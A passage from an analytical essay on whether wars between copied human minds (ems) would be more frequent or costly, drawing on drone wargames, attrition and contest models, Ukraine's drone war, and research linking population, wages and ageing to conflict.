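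Some real incidents fit the same pattern. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. When Iran destroyed a $130 million American drone in 2019, the United States answered with a cyberattack. Donald Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if somebody had been on board.

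A rival that expects a mild response may attack more often. Lin-Greenberg found in another wargame that players might be more willing to shoot down drones for this reason. Overall, he expects more frequent but generally less intense conflicts, according to *The Remote Revolution*, Boston University's account of a talk he gave.

Whether this means more war depends on how much replaceable soldiers increase armed incidents and how much they reduce escalation. Suppose two em cities have ten armed incidents a decade and 20% of them escalate, causing two wars. If replaceable soldiers tripled the number of incidents but cut the share that escalated to 5%, there would be 1.5 wars a decade. If the share fell only to 10%, there would be three. The drone studies show that both effects are plausible, but they don't measure either well enough to determine whether there would be more wars or fewer.

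There is also some evidence that replaceable forces make weaker threats. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more* (2019) describes a wargame in which military officers could choose between a crewed B-2 bomber and a similar uncrewed one. Some chose the crewed bomber because it showed "skin in the game". Many teams asked for both, since the uncrewed aircraft signalled capability. An em city might likewise have to risk something it could not replace to show that it cared about a dispute.

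*Ghost in the Machine*, a historical essay from 2025, is more pessimistic. It argues that wars fought with machines will be easier to start and harder to finish, especially if the two sides have similar technology and are fighting for survival. Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month in 2023, by one estimate, and kept fighting. The essay expects armies to go on killing people, because human suffering has the greatest effect on the political will to fight. Restraint after the loss of one aircraft in a crisis is therefore weak evidence of restraint in a major war.

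### How much is a copied soldier like a drone?

Unlike a drone, a copied soldier experiences the attack and has colleagues who may remember a conversation that her restored version does not. Her clan might feel little grief if her last backup was five minutes old, but much more if she had lived a subjective year since then, because that year of her life and whatever she learned in it would be gone.

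In Lin-Greenberg's survey, some of the officers read that the pilot of the crewed aircraft had been rescued or captured, so nobody had died. They still favoured a stronger response than officers who read about a drone. A soldier whose clan restores her from a recent archive is in some ways like a rescued pilot, since the enemy tried to kill her but did not end her life. Her side might be angrier than it would be about a lost machine, even if everybody agreed that she had survived.

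The comparison is weaker if ems become as used to deletion as Shulman expects. The officers grew up in a world where shooting down a pilot usually means trying to kill someone for good. Members of a superorganism might see the same attack as damage to equipment, in which case the drone results would fit them better.

Ems would probably fear the theft of a mind more than the loss of a copy. Hanson suggested they might prefer physical bodies with "skulls" rigged to self-destruct if anybody broke in. A clan might therefore respond more fiercely to the theft of one archive than to the destruction of many soldiers it could restore.

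## Would a war between copied minds still be expensive?

An army that can restore its soldiers from archives still has to supply machines to run them on, as Hanson pointed out in 1994. He wrote that soldiers with recent backups need not fear death, and that their commanders would lose only the soldiers' "bodies and brains" and keep their experience and skills. He saw this as the general trend towards cheap labour "translated into the military domain". Copying makes soldiers cheaper for the same reason it makes lawyers cheaper, and both sides in a war can use it.

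Copying saves more when training makes up more of a soldier's cost. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a fighter costs 100, with 60 for training and 40 for a body, a weapon and a computer. The first fighter costs 100 and each copy costs 40, however many are made, so an army of a thousand costs 40,060 instead of 100,000. If the whole army died, replacing it would cost 40,000. If training accounted for 90 of the 100, as it might for a rare specialist, replacing the army would cost only 10,000.

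Spending on human armies can rise while the number of soldiers falls. According to *Ghost in the Machine*, the United States had 1.5 million people on active duty in 2008 and a basic defence budget of about $480 billion. By 2024 it had 1.28 million and a budget request of $895 billion. Inflation explains part of the increase, but nearly 40% of the Pentagon's 2025 request was for developing and buying weapons and other equipment.

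Hanson added that we can infer little about "the relative expense of offense vs. defense" from soldiers being cheap. If an attacker needs three soldiers to dislodge one defender, it still needs three when soldiers cost half as much. But this assumes that copying cuts the cost of attack and defence in the same proportion, which it might not.

Suppose a city's defences cost 100, with 20 spent on training and 80 on walls and machines, and an attack strong enough to beat them costs 200, with 150 spent on training and 50 on machines. If copying makes the training almost free, the attack costs about 50 and the defence about 80, so attacking becomes cheaper than defending. Hacking might work like this, since an intruder needs a lot of skill and little equipment, although defenders need skill too. Hanson's view that copying favours neither side is a sensible starting assumption, but he did not show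 that it holds for every kind of weapon.

### What a war would destroy

In his summary of the chapter on conflict in *The Age of Em*, Hanson writes that although ems need not fear death, "they'd fear war's destruction". They would have good reason to, because they depend on physical infrastructure that a war could destroy. As the book's *Introduction* explains, even an em who lives entirely in virtual reality needs computer hardware, energy, cooling, land, buildings and communication lines, and somebody has to pay for them all.

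An em spends about as much on energy and cooling as on renting its hardware. Pipes fill roughly half of an em city's volume, and they might carry ice slurry in and nearly boiling water out. An attacker could therefore shut down a district by breaking its pipes or cutting its power, without hitting any computers. Hanson also expects builders to put up em towers quickly from modular units and join the towers together to resist wind. These towers would withstand earthquakes less well than our buildings do, and would probably cope badly with bombs too.

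A state could protect its computers by scattering them across the countryside, but its ems could then no longer meet without delay, which is why they gather in cities. Human governments face a similar choice when they consider moving factories away from a border, but human workers can talk by telephone without noticing a delay.

Ems without hardware would also be worse off than human refugees. People who lose their homes can live in tents and look for work, but an em that loses its computer stops running and stays in an archive until somebody builds or rents it another. If wages are close to the cost of hardware, as Hanson expects, most ems would have little saved for a replacement.

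War might be less expensive for ems because they could rebuild quickly. If their economy doubles every month, a city that loses half its hardware can return to its old size in a month. Hanson also expects fast growth to make short-lived equipment more attractive, so a bomb would destroy some machines that were due for replacement anyway.

However, a neutral city of the same original size would double during that month, and would stay twice as large as the city that fought if both kept growing at the same rate. Fast growth shortens the time a city needs to recover its old size, but the city still loses half its relative wealth and power. In a world as competitive as Hanson's, that would be a serious loss even if nobody died for good.

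### When cheaper fighting lasts longer

The cost of a war of attrition depends partly on how long it lasts, and the two sides can afford to fight longer if each day costs them less. The earlier bargaining examples left this out by treating the cost of a war as a fixed amount that cheap soldiers would reduce.

The biologist John Maynard Smith developed the standard model of attrition in the 1970s to explain contests between animals. Two rivals want the same prize, and each uses up resources every day it stays in the contest. When one gives up, the other takes the prize, and neither gets back the resources it used.

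Suppose the prize is worth 100 to each side and fighting costs each side 10 a day. A should stay another day if there is more than a 10% chance that B will give up that day, since 10% of 100 is 10, and leave if the chance is lower. B reasons the same way about A. The model therefore has a balanced outcome, called the symmetric mixed equilibrium, in which each side gives up at a rate of 10% a day and neither can predict when the other will.

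Because either side can end the war by giving up, it ends at a rate of 20% a day and lasts five days on average. The two sides together lose 20 a day, so in an average war they lose 100, the full value of the prize.

If copying cuts the daily cost to 1 for each side, each gives up at a rate of only 1% a day, so the war lasts 50 days on average. The two sides together pay 2 a day, so the total cost again averages 100. In general, if the prize is worth V and each side pays c a day, the average war lasts V/(2c) days. The combined daily cost is 2c, so the total cost averages V, whatever the value of c.

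The daily cost doesn't affect the average amount spent on a war because each side chooses how much to spend before it gives up. If each day costs less, the same spending pays for more days. In the earlier example, where copying cut the price of a fighter from 100 to 40, a daily cost of 10 would fall to 4 if fighters were the only expense. The average war would then last 12.5 days instead of five, and the two sides would lose two and a half times as many fighters for the same money. Ems running at a thousand times human speed would also experience a 50-day war as lasting about 137 years.

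Some wars would cost much more than the average. In this model, 37% of wars cost more than the prize is worth, and about 14% cost more than twice its worth. Past spending gives neither side a reason to stop, because a side that leaves cannot recover the money it has spent.

On average, each side wins half of the prize and spends 50 on the war, so it gains nothing by fighting. Any peaceful division would be better for both, so the bargaining range covers the whole prize, even when the daily cost falls from 10 to 1. This is the best reason to doubt that cheap soldiers would reduce what rival cities could gain from a deal.

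The same model has other equilibria in which nobody fights. If A is ready to hold out for more than ten days at a cost of 10 a day, B would have to spend more than the prize is worth to outlast it. B therefore does best to yield at once, and A gets the prize at no cost. B could equally be the stubborn side. At a cost of 1 a day, the stubborn side would need to be ready to fight for more than 100 days. The model does not determine which equilibrium will occur, so it cannot show that a dispute between copied minds would lead to a long war.

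It also gives a strange answer if only one side's soldiers become cheap. Suppose fighting costs A 1 a day and B 10 a day. Both sides remain unsure whether to stay only if B gives up at a rate of 1% a day and A at 10%. A would win only one war in eleven, despite having the cheaper army. It seems much more likely that B would yield early, expecting A to outlast it. So the result that wars cost the same whatever the price of soldiers is most convincing when both sides can copy soldiers.

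### Buying a better chance of victory

The outcome of many wars depends more on the size of the armies than on which side waits longer. The economist Gordon Tullock devised a simple model of such contests to study lobbying, where rivals spend money to win a favour from a government. When the model is applied to war, each side's chance of winning equals its share of all the soldiers, so if A has 60 soldiers and B has 40, A has a 60% chance.

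Say A buys x soldiers at a price of c each, and B buys y. With a prize worth 100, A's average gain is:

100 × x/(x + y) − cx

A should keep buying soldiers until one more would cost as much as the improvement in its chances is worth. If both sides do this and pay the same price per soldier, each spends 25, whatever that price is. At a price of 1, each side buys 25 soldiers, and at a price of 0.25, each buys 100. The armies are four times as large at the lower price, but each side still has a 50% chance of winning, and together they still spend half of what the prize is worth.

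The table also shows what happens if only A can copy its soldiers. A price of 0.40 corresponds to the fighter whose cost fell from 100 to 40.

| Price of a soldier | A's soldiers | B's soldiers | A's chance of winning | Each side spends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for both | 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 |
| 0.25 for both | 100 | 100 | 50% | 25 |
| 0.40 for A, 1 for B | 51 | 20 | 71% | 20 |
| 0.25 for A, 1 for B | 64 | 16 | 80% | 16 |

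When A's soldiers cost a quarter as much as B's, A wins 80% of the time. B spends less because extra soldiers would barely improve its chances, and A spends less because it already has a large lead. Total spending and the width of the bargaining range both fall from 50 to 32. War would be worth 64 to A on average and 4 to B. If B then learned to copy soldiers as cheaply as A, spending would return to 25 each and the range would widen back to 50.

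Both models therefore suggest that cheap soldiers reduce the cost of war most when only one side has them. This fits the earlier finding that the dangerous period may come when one city can copy soldiers and its neighbour cannot.

The figure of 25 depends on how much an advantage in numbers improves a side's odds of winning. If having twice as many soldiers gave a side odds of four to one instead of two to one, equal rivals would spend 50 each, which together equals the value of the prize. If a side needed four times as many soldiers to get odds of two to one, the rivals would spend only 12.5 each. In all these cases, the price of a soldier doesn't affect how much each side spends, provided both pay the same price.

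For the models to apply, both sides must also be able to spend their savings on more soldiers. If training became free, a city with no spare computers still could not quadruple its army until its factories had made more hardware. Until then, cheap training would reduce what it spent on the war. The models therefore describe long rivalries better than crises in which each side must fight with what it already has.

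### Ukraine's cheap drones

The war in Ukraine shows how two large armies responded when drones, one of their main weapons, became cheap and plentiful. Ukraine aimed to make a million in 2024. By July 2026 it was making 10 million a year and hoped to reach 20 million, according to President Volodymyr Zelensky (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Ten million a year is more than 800,000 a month, over eighty times the number Ukraine was losing each month in 2023.

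Russia has expanded its production too. Federalna's *Ukrajina najavila povećanje proizvodnje dronova u odgovoru na rusku agresiju* (2026) reports a Ukrainian army estimate that Russia would make more than seven million small first-person-view drones in 2026. Pilots steer these using live video from a camera on the drone, often straight into a target. Ukraine's defence minister wants Ukraine to make more of them than Russia in 2027.

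The war is still expensive for Ukraine, despite cheap drones. The h.ua article *Уряд схвалив проєкт держбюджету на 2027 рік* (2026) puts defence and security spending in Ukraine's draft 2027 budget at 4.885 trillion hryvnias. This is about 44% of GDP and 12% more than in 2026. Arms and equipment take 2.3 trillion, and soldiers' pay takes 1.8 trillion. Even if Ukraine paid no soldiers, the rest of the budget for defence and security would come to about 28% of GDP.

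Ukraine's finance minister, Sergiy Marchenko, said the country was directing "all possible internal resources of the state" to its defence, according to CNA's *Ukraine plans record defence spending in 2027* (2026). Those resources are not enough, as the army needs €150 billion for 2027 and has found €110 billion, according to Mukhina's *Ukrainian defense minister sets goals for 2027* (2026). The planned budget has a deficit of 15% of GDP and debt of more than 110%, according to УНН's *Бюджетная пропасть в 2027 году* ("Budget chasm in 2027", 2026).

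The fighting in Ukraine has also imposed costs beyond the money spent on soldiers. UN Ukraine's *World Bank, United Nations and the European Union issues Rapid Damage* estimates direct damage up to the end of 2025 at $195.1 billion, with the worst of it in housing, transport and energy, and wider social and economic losses at $666.7 billion. UN News' *Ukraine* (2026) puts the cost of recovery at almost $588 billion over ten years, nearly three times the country's 2025 GDP. An em city would be even more exposed to attacks on its energy supply, since its inhabitants could not run without electricity.

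Machine losses have not replaced human deaths either. *More than 700,000 Russian troops died in the war in Ukraine* (Meduza, 2026) uses a leaked database from Russia's statistics agency to estimate that officials had registered the deaths of 490,000 Russian service members by the end of September 2026, and that the total exceeds 700,000 when it includes the missing. *New evidence* (Khelemendyk, 2026) reports that October brought the longest unbroken ceasefire since 2022, but that peace was still out of reach in early November.

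This looks a lot like Tullock's contest, in which both sides respond to a lower price by buying more. It is weaker evidence about the total cost, because nobody knows what the war would have cost without drones. Ukraine might have needed far more soldiers, or it might have lost sooner. In the models, a side also spends more when it has more at stake, and Ukraine is fighting for its survival. The high stakes, rather than cheap weapons, could explain most of its spending.

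A drone is also more like ammunition than a copied soldier. Ukraine still has to train human pilots and find people to hold the ground, and its defence minister hopes that better technology will reduce the number it needs at the front. Copying would remove the shortage of people, which drones have only eased. Ukraine does show that a war can take almost half of a country's output even while one of its most important weapons is being made in the millions. Power stations, factories and weapons would be just as expensive to replace if soldiers could be copied cheaply.

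### Quick victories

The argument from attrition fails if one side can win before the daily costs add up. Suppose a surprise attack costs a city 2 and has a 70% chance of immediately winning a prize worth 100, with no other damage. If the attack fails, the two sides fight the war of attrition described above, which costs them a combined 100 on average. The expected combined cost of the war is 2 plus 30% of 100, or 32. If the attack had a 95% chance of success, the expected cost would be 7.

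Copied minds might be unusually well placed for this kind of attack. A city that broke into its rival's network could take over the computers undamaged, store or delete the minds running on them, and start copies of its own soldiers in their place. The winner would avoid most of the physical destruction that makes war expensive and would gain a larger army. Human conquerors sometimes capture factories intact, but they can't quickly turn the workers into their own citizens. Rivals would have strong reasons to protect themselves, for instance by keeping their most important computers off any shared network.

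Leaders can also be wrong about how quickly they will win. *Ghost in the Machine* points out that Putin invaded Ukraine, the second-largest country in Europe, with about 150,000 troops. In 1968 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev used four times as many to suppress a rebellion in Czechoslovakia, which was roughly a fifth of the size. Putin's small force suggests that he expected little resistance, but nearly five years later the war had still not ended. In the 1950s the American general Matthew Ridgway warned against relying on air and sea power as the "cheap and easy way" to win, because a failed attempt could require large numbers of ground troops.

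Even if a war of attrition would be ruinous, the prospect deters only leaders who expect one. Cheap soldiers could weaken that deterrence if they lead a government to expect an easy attack, when the hard part is destroying its rival's hardware or breaking into its network.

### Leaders who don't pay

A war can also be very expensive for a country even if the ruler who starts it feels little of the loss. Suppose two rulers each value a prize at 100 but feel only a tenth of their country's losses. Fighting costs each country 10 a day, which its ruler counts as 1. In the symmetric equilibrium, the average war therefore lasts 50 days. Over those 50 days, the two countries together lose 1,000, ten times the value of the prize.

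Tullock's model gives a similar result. Each ruler is willing to bear a personal cost of 25, which means spending 250 of the country's money, so the two countries together spend five times what the prize is worth. In both models, total spending would stay the same if soldiers were actually cheap, but would multiply if rulers ignored most of the cost. War would then still be expensive, but the expense would do little to prevent it.

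In his Conversations with Tyler interview, Christopher Blattman uses the invasion of Ukraine as an example of what concentrated power can do, since Putin did not have to give much weight to losses that fell on other people. An em ruler might be even better protected than Putin, who can die in a war, because it could keep archived copies of itself in several neutral cities and expect somebody to restore it whatever happened at home.

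Hanson thinks strong central rulers are more feasible among ems than among humans. A ruler could run faster than its subjects and fill the most trusted posts with short-lived copies of itself. These copies would make it harder for a general or minister to restrain the ruler, but they might also disagree with it once they saw the war's effects.

He also suggests that competing cities might govern themselves through decision markets, in which traders bet on how a proposed policy would affect an agreed measure of success. If a city chose its long-term wealth as the measure, traders who expected a war to ruin its hardware would bet against the war. But if the city chose influence over its rivals, the same traders might bet in favor of an attack.

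## What do poor, crowded and ageing human societies suggest about copied ones?

In Hanson's forecast, ems are poor, which suggests more war, but most have lived for at least 50 subjective years, which suggests less. They also live in a few big cities, which suggests fewer small wars but more big ones.

Each part could be wrong about humans, or true of them for reasons that don't apply to ems. Poor ems would earn barely enough to pay for their hardware, but they need not suffer hunger, exhaustion or sickness. An old em could have 60 years of experience without a weakening body. Most of the evidence on poverty also comes from civil wars, which may have different causes from wars between states.

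### More people on the same land

Poor countries have more civil wars than rich ones, but this doesn't show that poverty or crowding causes them. War makes countries poorer, and bad government can lead to both poverty and war. Acemoglu, Fergusson and Johnson isolated the effect of population growth in *Population and Conflict* (2020).

In the 1940s, antibiotics, the insecticide DDT and public health campaigns began to cut deaths from infectious disease around the world. Most of the breakthroughs came from a few industrial countries, so other countries' gains depended largely on how much disease they already had. For each country, the economists added up the 1940 death rates from 13 diseases, including malaria and tuberculosis, and set each rate to zero once a global remedy for that disease arrived. The fall in these predicted death rates accounts for about half of the population growth between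 1940 and 1980. The economists used only this part of the growth to estimate how a larger population affected civil war.

Over those 40 years, the population of a typical country in the sample nearly doubled. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that growth of this size caused about 4.2 more years of civil war in the 1980s than in the 1940s. Before 1940, the countries that later gained most from the new medicine had not been growing faster or becoming more violent than others, which makes it more likely that population growth was the cause.

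The direction of the estimated effect seems more reliable than its size, which is surprisingly large. The average country spent about 0.7 years in civil war during the 1940s and 1.2 years during the 1980s, an increase of only half a year. If population growth added 4.2 years, other changes must have removed almost four. The estimated effect is also about half as large when the comparison extends to the 2000s, and the sample leaves out most of sub-Saharan Africa.

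The economists' explanation goes back to Thomas Malthus. If land and technology stay the same, each extra worker adds less to output than the one before, so wages fall and land becomes more valuable. Suppose a country has 100 plots of land, and its output is the square root of the product of the number of people and the number of plots. In a competitive market, half of this output would go to workers and half to landowners.

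| People | Output | Wage per person | Rent from ten plots | The same rent, in wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 5 | 10 |
| 400 | 200 | 0.25 | 10 | 40 |

When the population quadruples, the rent from ten plots doubles, and a worker who leaves the fields to seize those plots gives up half as much in wages.

Other results fit this explanation. Population growth led to more conflict over natural resources but had almost no effect on other conflicts. Nearly all of the extra civil war came in countries with slow economic growth. After Mexico's anti-malaria campaign, the population grew faster in the places most suitable for malaria. In the 1960s, those places had 3.0 violent protests per 100,000 people, compared with 1.6 elsewhere. Rates of peaceful protest were about the same. Most of the extra violence concerned natural resources.

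*People vs. Malthus* (Urdal, 2005) also found that conflict was more likely where high population growth and scarce land occurred together, but no strong link between conflict and population growth alone.

However, Acemoglu and colleagues found no effect of population growth on wars between countries, so their work supports Hanson's forecast about fighting within an em city more strongly than his forecast about wars between cities.

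### Would copies crowd each other?

An em population could grow much faster than any human one, but investors would fund a copy only if they expected her to earn more than her hardware costs, whereas children are born whether or not there will be work for them. An em economy that doubled every few weeks would also resemble the fast-growing countries in the sample, where extra people caused almost no extra civil war.

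The danger would be greater if growth stopped. A human who loses her job may join a rebellion to feed herself. An em who can't pay for hardware stops running, so she can't rebel unless somebody else pays. Her clan might still fight to get her running again.

Land in city centres would stay scarce however fast the economy grew, and ems would value it because they gain from being close enough to meet without delay. As ems multiplied, the owners of central sites could charge more rent, and rivals would have more reason to seize those sites. But Hanson expects wages to take a larger share of total income than they do today, which would leave a smaller share for rent.

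Migration could relieve some of the pressure. People who can move to better land have less reason to conquer it, and an em could move to another city as a file if the city let her in. But free movement of ems would tend to even out wages but not land ownership, so landowners would still have something to fight over.

Ems might also lose a protection against violence that industrial societies have. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that violence is less profitable in an industrial economy than in a farming one, because it disrupts factories and supply chains and skills are hard to seize. An invader can capture a hospital but can't easily make its surgeons work well. But if it captured the archive of an em surgeon, it could start many copies and keep those that cooperated.

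Hanson has suggested that crowding also makes war easier to fight. In a passage that Econlib quotes, he argues that foragers had little war because their enemies were far away, were hard to find and owned little worth taking. Denser settlement made targets easier to reach. Em cities would be very easy to find, with towers full of valuable computers in fixed places.

But he also thinks war became more common and then less common, and people kept crowding together during the decline. *World Peace, Thanks To Old Men?* (Hanson, 2001) summarised earlier research as finding little connection between war and either population density or changes in it. We can therefore infer little from crowding alone about whether two em cities would fight.

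### Low wages and willing fighters

Low wages could lead to more fighting by making it easier for armed groups to recruit. Economists call this the opportunity-cost effect, because a worker who joins an armed group gives up the wage from another job. If a farm pays 10 a day and an armed group offers 8, few workers will join for the money. But if the crop's price collapses and the farm pays only 6, the same offer becomes attractive.

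Wealth can also cause violence by giving armed groups more to steal, which is called the rapacity effect. A rise in income can therefore reduce fighting if it goes mainly into wages, or increase it if it goes mainly into things people can take by force.

Dube and Vargas (2009), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, tested both effects in Colombia, where guerrillas, paramilitaries and the government were fighting a civil war. They used world coffee and oil prices and records of more than 21,000 incidents between 1988 and 2005 to compare places that produced a lot of each commodity with places that produced little or none.

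Growing coffee takes a lot of labour, so its price affects wages. Between 1997 and 2003 the price fell by 68%. In the average coffee-growing municipality, the fall caused 4% more guerrilla attacks, 7% more paramilitary attacks and 6% more casualties than in areas without coffee. Wages in coffee-growing areas fell too, which made recruits cheaper. Paramilitary groups reportedly paid more than the minimum wage, and guerrilla groups gave their members food and clothing.

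Producing oil takes little labour, so a higher price mainly gives armed groups more to steal. The price rose by 137% between 1998 and 2005, and paramilitary attacks rose by an extra 13% in the average oil-producing municipality and 27% in the average municipality that transported oil. Thieves drilled so many holes in the main pipeline that it became known as "the flute". Armed groups also took oil royalties from local governments.

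Dube and Vargas checked whether farmers had switched from coffee to coca, the plant used to make cocaine, because that could itself have caused violence. Satellite images showed no such shift in the coffee regions. The two researchers found that crops such as sugar and bananas followed the same pattern as coffee, and that coal and gold followed the same pattern as oil. Nelson (2023) also supports the opportunity-cost argument, but finds that lower farm incomes lead only dominant rebel groups to start more hostilities.

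The evidence that low wages can increase violence is therefore fairly good, but the effect in Colombia was modest. A price fall of more than two-thirds raised each measure of violence by less than a tenth.

It is less clear that low wages would have this effect among ems, because cheap labour lowers the value of what an economy produces as well as the cost of a soldier. Suppose a city has a million ems who all earn the same wage. If it turns 100,000 of them into soldiers, it gives up 10% of its wage income. A human country that drafted a tenth of its workers would lose about the same share, even if each worker earned a hundred times as much as an em.

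In Colombia's coffee regions, wages fell while much of what armed groups could steal kept its value. Low em wages would encourage fighting in the same way only if fighters could seize something valuable compared with a day's work. Computers are the obvious candidate. Like oil, they would be valuable to whoever seized them, because a thief could use them to run other minds. In Hanson's scenario, the hardware and utilities that keep an em running cost at least about a quarter of her wage.

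The workers who joined Colombia's armed groups also had some choice, whereas a poor em might have little chance to change sides, because clans and investors would decide which ems existed and what jobs they did. A rebel leader could still tempt her with running time. A copy due for deletion in an hour would lose very little by deserting, although competition might favour copies who don't mind deletion.

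Some evidence suggests that states become more likely to fight each other as they grow richer. *The Coming Pax Geriatrica* (Haas 2025) cites research by the economists Mark Harrison and Nikolaus Wolf showing that states started more military disputes as their total output and output per person grew. A bigger economy makes it easier for a government to pay for a war. An em city's workers would earn low wages, but its economy would be huge and fast-growing, so its government could afford a large army. The size and growth of that economy are a better reason to expect war between em cities than the workers' poverty is.

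### Fewer young men

Hanson predicted in a 2001 essay that the world would become more peaceful as its population aged. He drew on work by Christian Mesquida and Neil Weiner, who counted the men aged 15 to 29 for every 100 men aged 30 or over in each country. Countries with a higher ratio tended to have many more combat deaths. Hanson read their graph as showing that median deaths fell by a factor of two to three for every ten-point drop in the ratio.

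The world average had fallen from 84 in 1980 to 62 in 2000, and forecasters expected it to reach 47 by 2020. Hanson therefore predicted that median war deaths would at least halve each decade. He expected a smaller fall in average deaths, perhaps 30% a decade, because the countries with the most young men were ageing more slowly.

Events since then have counted against this prediction. Haas reports that the number of military conflicts led by states nearly doubled between 2012 and 2022. Russia's population was ageing when it invaded Ukraine in 2022, which shows that an old population doesn't guarantee peace. But one war doesn't refute the whole pattern, because Hanson had warned that average deaths could vary a lot.

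Haas replies that young countries start most of the fighting. Between 2012 and 2023, people aged 65 and over made up an average of 5% of the population in the main states that started violent conflicts, about half the 2024 average for all countries. But young countries also tend to be poorer, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of age.

*The Demographic Transition Theory of War* (Brooks, Brooks and colleagues, 2019), which Haas co-wrote, offers more careful evidence on wars between states. Their summary, *Why Old Societies are the Most Peaceful* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2019), puts the risk of conflict about a quarter to a third below its peak once a country's median age passes 30. They found similar drops when life expectancy passes 75 years and when fertility falls below two births per woman. A review for ISSF, a forum on international security, notes that the risk does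 not peak in the very youngest societies.

An em city would be hard to place on these scales. Its median age might be over 50, well past the threshold for peace. Its life expectancy could be an hour or several centuries, depending on whether we count short-lived copies as separate people. Its "fertility" would be far higher than any human society's, because a single em could have a million copies.

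Researchers studying civil wars have paid more attention to youth bulges, meaning populations with an unusually large share of young adults. Smithsonian magazine's *The Age of Peace* reports that developing countries where more than 40% of people are aged 15 to 29 are 2.5 times more prone to internal conflict. It attributes this to high unemployment, youthful exuberance and peer pressure.

Acemoglu and colleagues found that population growth led to more civil war, and tested whether young populations, which Henrik Urdal had linked to conflict, could explain this. The effect remained after they allowed for the share of people aged 15 to 34. In their simpler comparisons, a larger share of young people went with less conflict, if anything. They caution that this is not a clean test of youth bulges, because population growth changes how many young people a country has. But the results weaken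 the case that young people are the main problem.

### Old minds without old bodies

Haas gives several reasons why ageing should make states more peaceful, but most of them would not apply to ems. One reason is that ageing slows economic growth, which leaves less money for war. He notes that people tend to be most productive in their 40s, so output is lower when many workers are past that age. Investors could keep nearly all of an em city's workers close to their most productive age, so the city could be old and still grow quickly.

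Pensions and health care also compete with armies for money. Haas reports that states become significantly less likely to start military disputes once social welfare takes more than 25% of the government's budget. An em can retire by running very slowly, which costs almost nothing, so retired ems would take little money away from a city's military.

Countries with ageing populations also run short of recruits. By 2050, East Asia will have 42% fewer people aged 18 to 23 than it had in 2020. An em city could make as many copies of one 20-year-old soldier as it had hardware to run, so we couldn't infer the age or size of its army from the average age of its citizens.

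The Strategy Bridge's *Res ad Triarios Venit* raises a similar objection to the human version of the argument, that autonomous weapons could cancel out or even reverse the peaceful effect of ageing. Haas answers that armies still need people to hold territory and fight insurgents. He cites a 2022 Congressional Research Service report that concluded uncrewed aircraft would probably need at least as many military personnel as crewed ones. This answer would fail for ems, because the personnel could be copied too.

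Haas's remaining reason is that older people are less keen on war, and this could carry over to copied minds. A 2006 Pew analysis of American surveys from the early 1960s to the mid-2000s found that the elderly were consistently the most wary of using military force. Since the surveys cover more than 40 years, the pattern probably doesn't come from one generation's experiences. Surveys in China in the 2010s also found that older people were less willing to send troops. Hanson expects older ems to prefer peace to excitement, and to be more trusting and agreeable.

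Whether ems would keep this preference depends on what causes it. If people become calmer because they have seen more of life, a 60-year-old em should be calm too. If the cause is declining health or changing hormones, an em's designers might omit or adjust it. The surveys don't separate these explanations.

Hanson explained young men's violence partly by evolution, suggesting that they compete for mates, and for the resources that attract mates, unless older men restrain them. Ems don't need sex to reproduce, and a clan grows by finding investors, so they would gain less from this kind of competition. But ems would inherit human desires, and Hanson expects the demand for sex and romance to persist.

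If Mesquida and Weiner's pattern held even in a society with no young men, median war deaths there would be at least 25 times lower than at a ratio of 47. No human country is close to having no young men, so the figure is only a guide to how much could depend on age. The age of the people who decide on war would probably matter most. A city whose leaders and voters were all over 50 might be cautious even if its soldiers were 20, but a ruler could choose young advisers because they were bolder.

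### A few big cities

Hanson's forecast of fewer but bigger wars follows partly from arithmetic. If a million ems live in 1,000 towns of equal size, and each town could fight any of its six nearest neighbours, there are 3,000 pairs of possible enemies. There are only ten pairs if the same ems live in five cities that can all reach each other.

If each pair is equally likely to fight in both cases, wars become 300 times rarer but each involves 200 times as many ems, so the average number of ems at war falls by a third. Concentration could therefore make wars much larger without changing the total amount of fighting very much. Each pair's chance of war might also change, since bigger cities would have more to lose.

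The historical evidence is mixed. Hanson's 2001 essay describes wars as perhaps a bit deadlier in periods when they are less frequent, which fits his forecast, but it also reports that the number of great powers seems to make little difference. The economists Adamson and Koyama studied the ancient Mediterranean and found that violence not involving Rome declined as Rome took over. Among other empires, however, they found more battles when empire sizes were more concentrated. Among Greek city-states, violence was higher when the states were more unequal, but the difference was not statistically significant.

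More battles don't necessarily mean more wars, because one long war between two large empires can include dozens of battles. So the finding about empires is compatible with Hanson's forecast but doesn't confirm it.

Inequality between cities could matter as much as their number. Hanson expects em cities to be more unequal than ours, and he noted in a 2001 essay that wars are rare between countries of very unequal power. The weaker side usually has good reason to give in. Five em cities of very different sizes might therefore fight less than five equal ones, although the smaller cities would have to accept worse terms.

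Bigger cities would also have to keep the peace among their own residents. When a thousand towns merge into five cities, their old disputes over land and power become internal ones, and bad government could turn them into civil wars. The evidence linking crowding and low wages to war is strongest for civil wars.

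## Does the speed of training and copying reward whoever strikes first?

An em city with enough computers could raise an army in a day. At a thousand times human speed, a soldier could finish a two-year course in under 18 hours, and the city could then copy her onto every machine it was willing to take from civilian work. Shulman imagines a state copying saved minds "billions of times" to staff its army, bureaucracy and police. A human country has to train each recruit separately and eventually runs out of young people, while an em city's army would be limited by its supply of computers, robot bodies and weapons.

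Part of this mobilisation would be almost instant. If a city with a million computers used half of them to run one soldier each, it would have 500,000 soldiers within hours. Building robot bodies for them, or another million computers, would take as long as the factories needed. Hanson argues that running ems faster should not make the economy grow much faster. Some training would also be slow, because a soldier learning to control a full-sized robot has to wait for its limbs to move, unless a simulation is good enough.

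An army's quality could change as quickly as its size. Hanson expects ems to want large differences in ability among trainees and small ones among workers, so an army would probably train many candidates and copy the best. If a trainer produced a much better pilot, copies of her could be flying every aircraft the next day, and a rival counting aircraft would not detect the improvement.

### Hitting the computers first

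Fast mobilisation weakens one old reason for attacking first, which is to catch the enemy before it has called up its reserves. If B notices that A is switching its computers from running lawyers to running soldiers, B can do the same within hours. But B needs working computers to do this, so A would gain most from a surprise attack on them.

Suppose A and B have a million computers each, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the computers still working, as in Tullock's contest. A surprise cyberattack that disables half of the victim's computers gives the attacker a 67% chance of winning. If each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of the prize by fighting, each needs at least 57% of the prize to prefer peace to striking first. Those shares add up to 113%, so no division of the prize satisfies both.

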